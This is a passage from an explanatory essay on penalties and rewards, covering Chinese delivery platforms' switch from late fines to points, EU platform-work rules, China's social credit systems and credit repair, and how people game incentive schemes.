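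Under an agreement of June 2026, the courier service SF Intra-city still deducts money for late orders, but riders can recover all of it by completing a challenge (郭, 2026, *企业与骑手坐下来谈 超时扣款能“挣”回来*). SF also promised not to deduct money or points when a delay is not the rider's fault.

### Eighty cities, twenty-two or a hundred

Reports seem to contradict each other on how many cities Meituan had switched to points. In December 2024 the news site TechNode wrote that the switch had already reached 80 cities. Eight months later, TMTPost's *Meituan to Fully Eliminate Overtime Penalties for Delivery Riders* (2025) gave the number as 22.

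| Date | Cities | Riders covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 80 | All "Meituan Express" riders | TechNode |
| December 2024 | 1 (Quanzhou) | Crowdsourced | 赵 |
| From March 2025 | 4 | Crowdsourced | TMTPost |
| August 2025 | 22 | Crowdsourced | TMTPost |
| Mid-October 2025 | Over 30 | Not specified | Guo and Wang |
| Late October 2025 | 100 | Not specified | Zheng |

Most of the contradiction disappears if the counts cover different riders. "Meituan Express" appears to be a translation of the Chinese name for dedicated riders, whose fines Meituan had been removing since 2022. TechNode adds that Meituan would do the same for the other groups by the end of 2025. The numbers from 1 to 22 are for the later programme for crowdsourced riders.

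The two October figures are harder to reconcile. Meituan may have expanded quickly to meet its deadline, leaving the figure of "over 30" out of date. Or the 100 may include cities where only dedicated riders had stopped paying fines.

The date when late fines fully ended is also uncertain. The head of Meituan's rider protection team says the rule took full effect in the third quarter of 2025 (华龙网, *商家出餐晚了 配送超时由谁担责？*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the promise in late August to finish by December and with the trials still under way in October. *Delivery platform reforms prioritize riders' safety over speed* (Ji, 2026) dates the end of late fines to early 2026, which fits the other reports better. By the time the All-China Federation of Trade Unions presented the agreements in November 2026, most of Meituan's riders had probably been without late fines for months.

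### What a lost point costs

Under the new systems, a late order lowers a rider's score. Taobao Flash Shopping deducts at most two points per late order (许, 2026, *取消超时扣款折射治理温度*). Riders can win points back by delivering subsequent orders on time, as a rider in Changsha told Zheng.

When riders can recover points, whether they are suspended depends on how often they are late. Suppose that a rider makes 40 deliveries a day at 10 yuan each and starts with the maximum of 100 points. Each late order deducts 2 points and each punctual one restores 0.1. At 60 points the platform suspends the rider for a day, so the rider loses 400 yuan in earnings, and then resets the score to 100. All of these numbers except the 2 points are invented to illustrate how such a scheme works.

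| Late orders per day | Daily change in points | Days until suspension | Average cost per late order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.9 | Never | 0 yuan |
| 2 | −0.2 | 200 | 1 yuan |
| 4 | −4.4 | 9 | 11 yuan |
| 8 | −12.8 | 3 | 16 yuan |

Under the old system, with a fine of 10 yuan, each late order would have cost the rider 10 yuan in every row. Only frequent lateness costs riders more than the fines did. If riders are often late because they work in a district with slow lifts and bad traffic, the scheme punishes them for their surroundings.

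Platforms have reduced this problem by changing what they count as late. Meituan's software automatically adds time in more than 30 situations, such as a slow kitchen or a customer who doesn't answer the phone. It also removes the resulting bad reviews if the rider reports the problem at the time. The company plans to give difficult orders more weight when it calculates pay.

A low score can reduce a rider's income long before a suspension. 秦 welcomes the change but points out that it still links punctuality to order priority and the size of rewards. 许 is more critical and argues that riders will remain under invisible pressure unless platforms explain how they deduct points and at what score a rider starts to receive fewer orders.

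The deductions are penalties whenever they leave a rider with less work than before. For the many riders who rarely run late, they are closer to a warning. The platform sets the thresholds that determine which applies to a particular rider, and it can change them.

### What happened to deliveries and riders

Little data is available to settle whether the fines were necessary. 中国宁波网 reports, without giving a source, that late orders rose by 0.8 percent in some pilot cities. It also reports that complaints there fell by 12 percent. The 0.8 percent could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If 5 percent of orders had been late before, the new rate would be 5.04 percent or 5.8 percent, respectively. Either increase would be a small drawback of abolishing the fines, but the figures for late orders and complaints don't cover accidents, which were the main reason for abolishing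 them.

Meituan concluded that customers' experience and riders' interests remained stable during the trials. The company stands to benefit from that conclusion, and the newspapers that interviewed riders mostly quote satisfied ones. One told 中国宁波网 that he no longer panicked at red lights. Another said that the change had made little difference because he was usually punctual anyway, and that he would rather have 5 to 10 more minutes per order.

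Other rules changed at the same time, which makes it hard to credit the points alone. Li Xincang, who leads a team of more than 110 Meituan riders in Beijing, told Ji that riders used to carry up to 12 orders at a time on very tight deadlines. The system now limits them to six or seven and allows more time. A rider carrying half as many orders will be late less often under any incentive scheme. Meituan also still penalises riders by restricting their accounts for short periods after repeated traffic violations.

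The change also matters more to some riders than to others. Meituan counted 7.45 million riders in a report that Sixth Tone describes. About 48 percent worked fewer than 30 days a year, and only 11 percent worked more than 260. Full-time riders have a score to protect all year, but someone who delivers meals for three weeks in the summer may never reach a threshold and can leave without losing much.

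### Stopping the clock at red lights

Fines for lateness gave riders a reason to run red lights, and losing a point still does, though perhaps a weaker one. In July 2026 Suzhou began to include waiting time at junctions in the expected delivery time. The three platforms made their announcement in Beijing on 13 August.

Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) describes a delivery app that combines live traffic-light data from the traffic police with the rider's position, direction and route. When a rider stops at a red light, the screen shows how long it will last, and the app later adds the waiting time to the delivery window. Meituan had previously estimated these delays from past data, which was less accurate for electric bikes. The platforms also agreed to assume an average speed of no more than 15 kilometres per hour, and to stop lowering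 riders' service scores when kitchens are slow.

*三家平台上线红灯停表* (中国青年报, 2026) follows a Beijing rider for a morning. He met three red lights on two orders, and the system excluded a little over four minutes in total from his delivery time, or about two minutes per order. The trial started in three parts of Beijing, and Wuxi and Qingdao joined within days. Meituan was considering more than 20 other cities and expected to cover over a million riders by the end of the year.

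The timer removes the penalty for waiting at red lights, but riders are paid per order, so they could still decide to run a light to earn more. A rider who waits two minutes at red lights on each of 40 orders spends 80 minutes a day waiting. At 15 minutes per delivery, that is enough time for five more orders, worth about 50 yuan.

### Couriers whom the reform has not reached

The November 2026 agreements cover 18 large platforms and more than 25 million workers, but a courier's conditions also depend on the contractor or local station. 秦 and 许 warn that stations may keep deducting money under another name after the head office has promised to stop.

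According to *骑手新职业时代，小象盒马们掉队了* (景行, 2026), couriers who deliver groceries for supermarkets were still paying large fines in September 2026. A courier for Sam's Club said that the system deducted 200 yuan when an order was ten minutes late, and 400 yuan the next time. His station manager had couriers phone customers and ask permission to mark orders as delivered before they arrived. At another grocery platform, a courier earned almost 3,000 yuan for more than 800 orders in April. After deductions for housing, vehicle rental, lateness, absences and other items, he received 1 yuan. Nobody could explain some of the deductions when he asked about them.

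### Europe's rules on automated decisions

China has mostly left platforms and unions to negotiate how to replace fines, while the European Union has regulated how platforms make decisions. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers about 43 million people who work through apps. It presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

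Simet and Bacciarelli write that the directive requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and to consult workers' representatives before changing these systems. They add that only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. The European Commission's summary, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), also lists a right to human review of significant decisions and a right to contest decisions that affect working conditions.

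Member states had to write all this into national law by 2 December 2026, and most did not. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had adopted the necessary laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. About half of the other 24 were debating legislation. Eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had said that the country would be late. Two days later, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that four countries had met it. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is listed with the other three in the keywords of *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

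Countries that miss such deadlines can face fines from the EU's Court of Justice. In 2025 the court ordered Germany to pay 34 million euros for its delay in protecting whistle-blowers. Until countries pass their own laws, workers have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect people. The Dutch authority relied on that regulation in the Uber case. But the 171 drivers complained about events that began in 2018, and the fine came in 2026.

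China's labour ministry published a comparable draft rule in October 2026, IT之家 (2026) reports in *网约车司机、骑手权益新规*. It would bar platforms from stopping a worker's orders or closing an account without human review. It would also forbid the abuse of fines and entitle workers to a human reply within 48 hours when they dispute pay, ratings or a ban. The ride-hailing company T3, which had promised its drivers an answer within 72 hours, would have to reply faster.

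Human review suits decisions made at a definite moment, such as a suspension, provided the reviewer has enough time and information to overrule the software. It is harder to apply to a score that slowly reduces a rider's orders. A rider whose score slips from 95 to 90, and who then gets 28 orders a day instead of 30, may not notice the change and has no single decision to appeal. The riders in Bologna won because they challenged the ranking itself.

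## What do China's social credit systems reward and punish?

China has no national score for each citizen, although many people outside the country believe that the government scores citizens the way Chinese delivery platforms score riders. "Social credit" is a loose name for several systems in which Chinese authorities and companies record whether people and firms obey the law and pay their debts. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, published by the Berlin research institute MERICS and last updated in May 2022, notes that the official plan, which ran from 2014 to 2020, never included one score for everybody's behaviour. Foreign media expected a single integrated system to start in 2020, the plan's final year.

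### Four systems under one name

SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre, sorts the systems into four kinds.

| Kind | Who runs it | What it records | Typical consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklists, and the redlists that go with them | Courts and government agencies | Serious violations of the law, or good conduct | Public naming and bans, or honours and faster approvals |
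| Financial credit records | The central bank | Loans and late payments | Harder or easier borrowing |
| Commercial scores | Technology companies | Customer data, to predict creditworthiness | Perks for customers |
| City points schemes | Some city governments | Conduct that agencies and local committees report | Small perks and, in some cities, penalties |

Most people on the blacklists are there because they refused to pay a court-ordered debt although they had the money. Chinese speakers call them *laolai*, roughly "deadbeats". In 28 model cities where the government tested social credit policies, MERICS found that these defaulters accounted for 70 to 90 percent of blacklistings. The blacklists in those cities covered just over 700,000 people and companies, equal to 0.5 percent of the combined population.

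Commercial scores probably did the most to spread the idea of a national score. Alibaba's Sesame Credit, the best known, gives preferential treatment to customers it rates as trustworthy, and MERICS notes that people often mistake it for the official system. In 2015 the government allowed eight companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to run trial credit services. *Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards* (Engelmann, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that none of them received its own licence when the trial ended in 2017. The government kept the technology companies out of the official system because it feared side effects and a public backlash.

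City points schemes come closest to the popular image of social credit. SCCEI counts 19 of them among about 330 Chinese cities, so most people in China don't live under one.

The official system mainly targets companies, which the popular image of it leaves out. A company receives a separate rating in each field, so it can have the top grade for its taxes and the lowest for its customs declarations. According to CMS, an international law firm, the tax authorities use five grades and customs uses three.

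### How little of it is automated

MERICS calls social credit the least digitised of the Chinese state's technology-driven monitoring projects. Officials investigate, write reports and make the decisions, and they often share the results in Excel worksheets or through the messaging app WeChat. Only 10 to 25 percent of the records in various sector blacklists reached the central databases. Model cities boasted of collecting over a billion pieces of information, but MERICS found at most one or two items of real credit data per resident.

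On the website where Beijing publishes its lists, Engelmann and colleagues found in 2018 that 95.6 percent of the 131,485 blacklist entries for indebted companies carried the same publication date in June of that year. An office had probably collected the records earlier and uploaded them in one batch.

The typical mistake on a blacklist is therefore an official's poor judgement or a missing entry, rather than the faulty timing a courier might complain about. MERICS describes a foreign company whose serious offence appeared on one government platform but not on another where it belonged. Human decisions also leave room for personal influence, but the government still seems to prefer them, because a 2021 revision of the law on administrative penalties expresses the intent that humans evaluate evidence from digital systems.

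Chinese police also use high-tech surveillance. Their camera networks and data platforms, including one in Xinjiang, are far more intrusive than the social credit systems, and MERICS treats them as separate from social credit.

### One city's 389 rules

In *Trusting by Numbers* (2024), which SCCEI's brief summarises, the sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied the points scheme of a city they call Meritown. The city is in north-east China, has a million inhabitants and tracks a wider range of behaviour than any other city. Liu and Rona-Tas analysed its 2019 scoring rules and 45 other local policy documents, and checked legal databases to see whether the law already punished each kind of conduct. Between 2019 and 2022 they also observed three communities and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials.

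Every adult in Meritown starts with 1,000 points, which is level A on an eight-level scale from AAA to D. Of the 389 rules, 124 add points and 265 deduct them. Banks and the traffic police supply some of the data, and staff of village and residential committees report everyday matters such as how people dispose of their rubbish.

| Conduct | Points |
|---|---|
| Helping with disease control during the pandemic | +100 |
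| 300 hours of volunteering | +50 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |
| Working as a private tutor while teaching at a public school | −20 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |

The scheme gives residents rated AAA perks such as a discount on their heating bill, while the police monitor those rated D. Someone who does nothing remarkable stays at A and neither gains nor loses. Public servants, however, must earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and since 2020 they can earn them only by volunteering. Residents earn two points for every ten hours they volunteer, which is a small reward for a shopkeeper but helps a public servant avoid losing eligibility for promotion.

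Because all points go into one total, a person who abuses a relative and then volunteers for 300 hours is back at 1,000 points, the same score as a neighbour who did neither. A court would consider intent and circumstances, but the total doesn't reflect them. The penalties are also hard to justify by any common measure of harm, since a resident loses as many points for abusing a relative as for going bankrupt. At the usual rate for volunteering, a resident needed 50 hours to make up for not wearing a mask once.

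The city guards against some of this by treating 71 offences as severe, which means they lower a person's level at once, whatever the total. A drunk-driving conviction, for instance, takes someone from AAA to B. A quarter of the severe offences are political, more than in any other category, and two thirds of the political offences involve petitioning the local government. Petitioning is legal, but local officials dislike it because it draws attention to their failures.

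Most of the penalties repeat existing law. Liu and Rona-Tas found a legal sanction for 83 percent of the severe offences and 66 percent of the other punishable conduct. The city goes beyond the law when it punishes the remaining third of that other conduct, and it can do so quickly. Officials added the mask rule during the pandemic and created more rewards for volunteering when the city was campaigning for civic engagement.

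Rural residents do worse than urban ones. According to SCCEI, rural residents face 28 percent of penalties and get 6 percent of reward opportunities, while urban residents face 12 percent of penalties and get 48 percent of reward opportunities. These can hardly be shares of all the rules, because 81 percent of the reward rules apply to everybody. If they are shares of only the rules aimed at particular groups, about 11 of some 24 such rewards would be for urban residents and one or two for rural residents, and about 24 of roughly 87 such penalties would apply to rural residents and 10 to urban ones.

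A count of rules doesn't show how often officials apply them. The mask rule may have affected thousands of people and the bankruptcy rule only a handful, but the brief doesn't give the number of residents at each level. Meritown is also an extreme case, which Liu and Rona-Tas chose for its breadth. MERICS describes city schemes as voluntary and says that the central government has banned punishments for low scores. That doesn't fit Meritown's 2019 rules, which score every adult and include police monitoring as a possible penalty. Either the city has softened its rules since, or MERICS's account fits the bigger cities it cites better than places like Meritown.

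### Detailed penalties, unexplained honours

To change their behaviour, people need to know what a scheme rewards and punishes. To test how much the authorities tell them, Engelmann and colleagues downloaded records in 2018 from Beijing's credit website, which had over 25 million entries on three lists of bad behaviour and about 1.2 million on a redlist of good behaviour. They also collected 789 news stories about bad behaviour and 156 about good behaviour from the national website Credit China. They used software to group the stories by shared words, then closely read 46 typical ones.

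Every blacklist entry in the sample included the reason the person or company was listed, usually with a reference to a law. A separate list from the aviation authority named 946 people banned from flying for a year for reasons such as smoking on board or using a fake passport.

The redlist honoured "Taxi Stars", the "Top Ten Tour Guides" and "Five-Star Volunteers", but none of its entries included an explanation. The volunteers' entries did not state how many hours were required. The researchers guessed 1,500, because no listed volunteer had fewer. The highest total was 25,400 hours, equivalent to eight hours a day for almost nine years.

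The news stories had the same slant. Those about bad behaviour named an offence, nearly always an unpaid debt, and the agency that enforced the punishment. In those about good behaviour, someone gave up an advantage for the common good and received praise, and the person always refused any money offered.

Engelmann and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. First, a government can bar any number of people from first-class trains but has only so many first-class seats to give away, so it may not want to publish instructions for winning one. Second, agencies may have filled the blacklists with existing legal records that already cited the relevant article of law. Third, the authorities may want people to value honesty for its own sake. If ten good deeds reliably earned a train ticket, people might come to see honesty as a way to get rewards. Psychologists found this effect, called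 crowding out, when they rewarded people for enjoyable tasks.

The second reason is the simplest and assumes no hidden purpose. It would also explain why the redlist is vague only in places. Companies can find out what the tax authority looks at, such as declarations, invoices and audits, even if their redlist entry doesn't repeat it. Meritown published exact points for 124 kinds of good behaviour. The study also has less evidence on rewards than its size suggests. Its headline figure of 194,829 records is the sum of three lists of bad behaviour, and it gives no such total for the redlist entries examined.

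### Why a blacklist has more force than a city's rewards

A blacklist entry brings penalties from several agencies, whereas an offender used to face one court or agency and could carry on elsewhere. *Rule of Trust* (2018), an article on the legal side of social credit, identifies four mechanisms: gathering information, sharing it, labelling people and imposing joint sanctions. According to CMS, the consequences for a company include more inspections, slower or fewer permits and exclusion from government contracts. Customers may also leave, because anyone can look up the entry.

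An offender can choose to pay a fine and keep breaking the rule, as parents in Haifa did when daycares fined them for collecting their children late. A debtor who wants to leave the court's blacklist has to pay the debt itself. Citizens also can't switch to another provider to avoid the scheme, so the state doesn't have to compensate them for the threat of punishment, whereas a platform has to compensate workers who can leave.

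The penalties are poorly matched to the offences, however. A court in Wuhan banned people from leaving the country over a debt of 593.55 yuan, and MERICS observes that firms with tiny unpaid fines have shared a blacklist with firms that defaulted on billions. Suppose the bans cost a debtor the equivalent of 3,000 yuan a year. Someone who owes 600 yuan should pay at once, but someone who owes 300,000 would be better off paying only if the bans lasted more than a century. Unless the court can also seize debtors' property, the bans put the most pressure on those who owe least.

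Local officials have also used blacklists for matters that have little to do with trust. The city of Anqing blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid-19 patient. Some schools refused children whose parents were on the list of defaulters. The EU's AI Act restricts this sort of punishment in an unrelated area. *From Datafication to Data State*, by Cheung and Chen, criticises the system for judging people out of context and leaving them little room to defend their autonomy. MERICS stresses that sanctions affect few people. Both can be right, since a penalty that reaches one person in 200 may still ruin that person and frighten others.

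City rewards are weak by comparison. MERICS likens most of the schemes to airline loyalty programmes, in which the worst that can happen is missing a minor perk. Residents have to sign up, and only about 15 percent activated an account in Hangzhou, 5 percent in Xiamen and 1.5 percent in Wuhu. Fewer use it regularly. Generous rewards would attract more people, but the city would have to pay for them. Taking 500 yuan a year off the heating bills of 100,000 residents would cost 50 million yuan a year, whereas adding a name to a blacklist costs almost nothing.

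Some rewards also go to people who would have behaved the same way without them. For example, Zhengzhou redlisted all the hospitals it had assigned to treat Covid-19 patients.

### Whether behaviour changed

A large number of sanctions doesn't prove that people obey because of them. The stories that Engelmann and colleagues read offer slight evidence of an effect. In more than 40 percent of those about bad behaviour, the threat of blacklisting made the offender comply immediately. But the stories come from a government website, whose editors had good reason to choose debtors who paid, and the sample is small, at 26 stories.

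MERICS reports that the courts' lists of defaulters are thought to work well, but it doesn't measure how many debts the lists recover. It also reports that the share of companies on blacklists fell by 0.21 percentage points between 2018 and 2019, to 1.1 percent. Companies may have behaved better or, as MERICS suggests, new guidance may have made officials stricter about whom they listed.

In an online survey of about 2,200 people that Engelmann and colleagues cite, 80 percent viewed social credit schemes positively. This doesn't show that the schemes change behaviour, since people can approve of a scheme without it leading them to repay a loan. Respondents may also have been cautious in their answers.

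A convincing test would compare otherwise similar debtors, only some of whom the court had blacklisted, much as the Lima tax trial compared debtors with and without a firm deadline. A court with a backlog could do this by blacklisting defaulters in random order. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether a debtor paid because of the blacklist or because the court was about to seize a car.

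Low take-up by itself limits the effect that the voluntary city schemes can have. If a fifth of the participants in Wuhu behaved better because of their points, that would be 0.3 percent of the city's population. The scheme in Meritown covers everyone, so its effect could be larger, particularly on civil servants who need points for promotion. But an increase in recorded volunteering hours there would not show that anyone had become more trustworthy.

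People can respond only to penalties they know about. In a survey by the newspaper China Youth Daily, 83.9 percent of respondents feared being blacklisted without knowing it. That fear may make people more cautious in general, but they can't learn from it what to do differently.

### A list of permitted sanctions

Since 2020 the central government has mostly tried to standardise what local officials may punish and to make it easier to get off the lists. It does the first mainly through a national list of disciplinary measures. According to CMS, the state planning commission and the central bank issued the 37-page 2025 edition on 14 March of that year. It gives the sanctions for each kind of misconduct and the law or regulation behind them. The sanctions range from publishing the offence to banning a company from an industry. The two authorities released a draft of the 2026 edition for comment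 in February.

The list compiles existing sanctions and creates no new ones. This makes it useful as a limit on officials, who should now find a legal basis in it before punishing somebody for posting a video. The list doesn't make the underlying laws any fairer, though. MERICS notes that social credit also enforces censorship rules, and a sanction for breaking one of those can be legal.

### Getting a record removed

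Credit repair is China's procedure for removing a person's or firm's negative record. New measures, *信用修复管理办法*, took effect on 1 April 2026. They describe repair as a right, except where laws or central policy documents rule it out. They also divide records by severity, as CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* explains.

| Record | Typical trigger | Earliest application | Automatic removal |
|---|---|---|---|
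| Serious | Very large fine, loss of a licence, order to close | 1 year | After 3 years at most |
| General | Large fine, confiscation of illegal gains | 3 months | After 1 year at most |
| Minor | Warning, small fine | Depends on the case | After 3 months at most |

Regulators in particular industries can set their own definitions. To apply for credit repair, a company has to correct the violation, meet its legal obligations and sign a public commitment that its documents are genuine. It applies through the Credit China website, which passes the request to the authority that made the record. The company should get an answer within ten working days, or twenty in complicated cases.

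A company can't remove a serious record in the first year, so the record gives it no reason to correct the violation in the first month instead of the eleventh. The record disappears after three years anyway, so correcting the violation within the first year can save up to two years of exposure. If the correction costs more than two years of lost contracts, the company may prefer to wait, unless another penalty forces it to act.

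Forging the application is riskier. Suppose a company with nine months left on a general record submits false documents. If the forgery succeeds, the company avoids those nine months. If an official notices, the company gets a new public record for three years, which it can't have removed early. That is 27 months longer than the old record would have lasted. If a month of either record does the same damage, forgery reduces the expected damage only when the chance of detection is below one in four.

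Credit repair ends the use of a record without deleting it. Under the measures, government websites stop displaying the record, and authorities stop sharing and using it and lift the sanctions that followed from it, so a company regains its access to contracts and permits. 经济日报's *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, emphasises that the historical fact stays on file and only its status changes, from "not repaired" to "repaired".

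CMS adds that under the national rules for companies, good behaviour elsewhere can't compensate for a blacklisting. If customs blacklists a company, the company also loses its place on the tax authority's redlist. In Meritown's points system, by contrast, enough volunteering can make up for almost anything except the severe offences.

### A one-off pardon for small debts

On 22 December 2025 the People's Bank of China, the central bank, announced that it would stop displaying certain overdue payments by ordinary borrowers in its credit records. In a published explanation, its officials said that a payment qualified if it appeared in the bank's own system, dated from between 2020 and 2025 and was no larger than 10,000 yuan, and if the borrower settled it in full by 31 March 2026. Caixin's *China to Clear Small Overdue Personal Debts From Credit Records* (2025) presents the measure as relief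 for people whose finances had suffered during the pandemic.

A late payment normally stays visible on a credit record for five years, even after the borrower has paid. *央行发布一次性信用修复政策* (贺, 2025) reports that, under the central bank's one-time credit repair policy, the record of a qualifying payment would instead show a normal repayment status and an overdue amount of zero. The policy's limit applies to each overdue amount separately, so by the wording of the rule three late payments of 9,000 yuan each qualify, but a single one of 12,000 yuan does not.

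The policy was a gift to people who had already paid when the bank announced it, since it came too late to influence them. It rewarded those who still owed money for paying within a little over three months, by soon removing a record of late payment that would otherwise have stayed visible for years. The bank's deputy governor, Zou Lan, said that large or unpaid debts would continue to count against borrowers. Some people may still pay less punctually in future if they expect another pardon. Lenders also lose information, because a borrower who once paid late now looks like one who never did.

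This was also one of the most automated parts of social credit. In a notice to lenders, the central bank instructed its credit centre to find the qualifying records and change them without anyone having to apply. By the end of April, more than a million record holders in the Beijing area had benefited, according to *In the Beijing area, over one million entities* (2026), a report by the news service GMT8 Press that cites the bank's Beijing branch.

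Swindlers also profited from the policy. 华龙网's *警惕有偿征信修复骗局* (2026) warns of illegal agents who built a trade around it, from finding customers to training other agents. They charged people who didn't know that eligible borrowers received credit repair automatically.

### Grades for every company

China has no national score for individuals, but it is moving towards one for companies. On 29 March 2026 the central government issued a plan for rating them. *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (Backer, 2026) contains the plan and an English translation. The planning commission will assess each company's overall compliance with the law, and regulators will rate each company within its industry. Both will normally use four grades from A to D and update them at least once a year. A company with a D overall can't get an A in its industry.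 CMS expects the separate ratings to be combined into one at a later stage.

Under the plan, regulators will supervise companies differently depending on their grade and consider it when awarding subsidies. Banks may ask highly rated companies for less collateral. The government also encourages online platforms to send more customers to trustworthy sellers and to act together against untrustworthy ones. A seller with a mediocre grade could therefore lose business without breaking any rules.

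The plan includes several safeguards. Authorities have to publish the rating rules and handle appeals. They may not use ratings to keep companies out of a market or to protect local firms, and they may not reduce the public services a company is entitled to. Industry regulators have until the end of 2026 to clean up local rating schemes that don't follow national rules. The plan thus gives the central government more control over local officials as well as companies.

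Regulators continue to create new blacklists. In July 2026 the National Financial Regulatory Administration published trial rules for blacklisting severe violators for three years. Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in October. The credit repair measures also set three years as the longest a serious record can remain public.

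### A law that has not arrived

China's social credit systems rest on separate laws, ministry rules and policy documents. The government published a draft social credit law in November 2022, and CMS has seen no news of it since. The draft would have limited what goes into a credit report, required authorities to keep records based on official decisions for five years, and forbidden them to leak or invent credit information. Officials who breached their duties could have faced fines of up to 10 million yuan. The draft would not have introduced a general score.

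NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, a page that tracks the bill, still listed it as not yet enacted in January 2026. The 2026 legislative plan from the standing committee of China's parliament (全国人大常委会, 2026) doesn't include it among the 15 bills under continued discussion, the 19 new ones or the longer list of projects in preparation. The committee can add bills during the year, but *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (魏, 2026) doesn't list a social credit law among the bills the committee's spokesman announced on 30 October for its next session.

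Without the law, ministries can revise the lists of sanctions and the conditions for credit repair on their own, as they have done about once a year. A company that is wrongly listed can object to the authority that listed it, which must then review its own decision.

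## Which schemes are easier to game?

Whether rewards or penalties are easier to game depends mostly on how easily people can change the measurement without changing what it stands for. People game rewards by faking the behaviour that the software measures, or by doing it in a worthless form. They game penalties by hiding what happened, refusing work that might go wrong or starting again under a new name.

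### One task that counts and one that doesn't

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents predicted that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her geography students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

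In the model, tasks compete for the worker's attention, so paying for one draws attention away from the others. Suppose a courier is content to work attentively for 8 hours at a fixed wage. The platform asks for equal attention to speed, which the app measures, and care, such as riding safely and not spilling soup, which it doesn't. The day's value to the platform, in yuan, is 10 times the hours spent on speed times the hours spent on care, so neither is worth anything without the other. The platform then adds a bonus for speed, and the courier responds as follows.

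| Pay | Hours of speed | Hours of care | Value to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 4 | 4 | 160 yuan |
| Small speed bonus | 7 | 2 | 140 yuan |
| Large speed bonus | 10 | 0 | 0 yuan |

The small bonus makes the courier work an hour longer, and the app records 75 percent more speed, but the platform is 20 yuan worse off even before it pays the bonus. A fine for too little speed would have the same effect, since the courier's pay would again depend on speed but not on care.

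Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives for competing tasks should be. A fixed wage can be best even when the employer has a good measure of output. The employer can also split the job, so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and someone else does the rest.

In some experiments, workers paid for one part of a job don't neglect the rest. Alubaydli, Andersen and colleagues found in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* that paying workers per item could raise both quantity and quality compared with a fixed wage. Their explanation is that workers don't know how well the employer can check their work, and take payment per item as a sign that it can check well. Couriers who know exactly what their app records have less reason to infer this from how they are paid. Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri (2026) found in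 *Hierarchy and Performance Pay* that public employees who served farmers held longer meetings under performance pay, although a longer meeting is only an indirect sign of a better one.

### Just over the line

A threshold can make a scheme easier to game because it makes a single measurement worth far more than the others. Suppose a platform pays a bonus of 60 yuan for completing 40 orders in a day. A courier who has completed 39 could ask a friend to order a bottle of water, which would cost the two of them 15 yuan after the courier's delivery pay. The bonus would leave them 45 yuan ahead. If the platform instead paid 1.50 yuan for every order, which also comes to 60 yuan for 40 orders, they would lose 13.50 yuan on the fake order.

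The threshold also gives no extra incentive to a courier who has already completed 41 orders, or to one who has completed only 25 by the evening. Results therefore tend to bunch just above the threshold, as they did among car dealers who were paid their bonuses in advance. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites research on New York's high-school exit exams, where teachers raised scores that fell just short of a pass.

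Thresholds can cause bunching whether they trigger rewards or penalties. If a platform suspends couriers whose score falls to 60 points, a courier with 61 has a strong reason to hide a late delivery, while one with 95 has almost none. Using a single score for rewards and penalties also lets people offset penalties with rewards, as residents of Meritown can by volunteering after most offences.

Paying the same small sum for every act removes the jump in reward, but it still encourages fakes that take almost no effort, such as opening a lesson in an app without reading it.

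### Bonuses in return for votes

When software can't judge who deserves a reward, an employer can let colleagues vote on it, but they may sell their votes. *Power to the Personnel?* (Kala and McKelway, 2026) reports a trial in small Indian firms that make hand-knotted carpets. The details here come from Altiorem's summary of the same name.

For twelve weeks, 125 firms awarded bonuses every fortnight. Each bonus was a tenth of the firm's average monthly earnings, or 300 to 1,200 rupees. The researchers randomly assigned firms to let workers vote for the winner, let the manager choose or hold a public lottery.

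Even in the lottery firms, 72 percent of workers said that winners shared the bonus, so sharing alone isn't evidence that workers traded votes for a share. But workers in the voting firms were 37.7 percentage points more likely to say they had received a share because they had voted for the winner.

Such a trade is easy to arrange. In a firm with ten voters and a bonus of 1,000 rupees, a worker who promises 100 rupees to each of five colleagues has a majority and keeps 500. In the voting firms, 23 percent of winners had won before, compared with 7 percent in firms where the manager chose the winner.

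Voting still raised attendance by 4.1 percentage points. On an average day, 48.3 percent of workers in the lottery firms were present. Workers may have come in partly to campaign, since colleagues vote for people they see.

### Drivers who logged off together

Surge pay rewards drivers for going where there are too few of them, so drivers can earn it by creating a shortage. At Reagan National Airport, near Washington, drivers switched off their apps together shortly before flights landed, then switched them back on once the fare had risen. One driver put the surcharge at between $10 and $19 in a television interview quoted by the travel blog Live and Let's Fly. The drivers said Uber paid them too little. Uber called the practice fraudulent, according to Business Insider.

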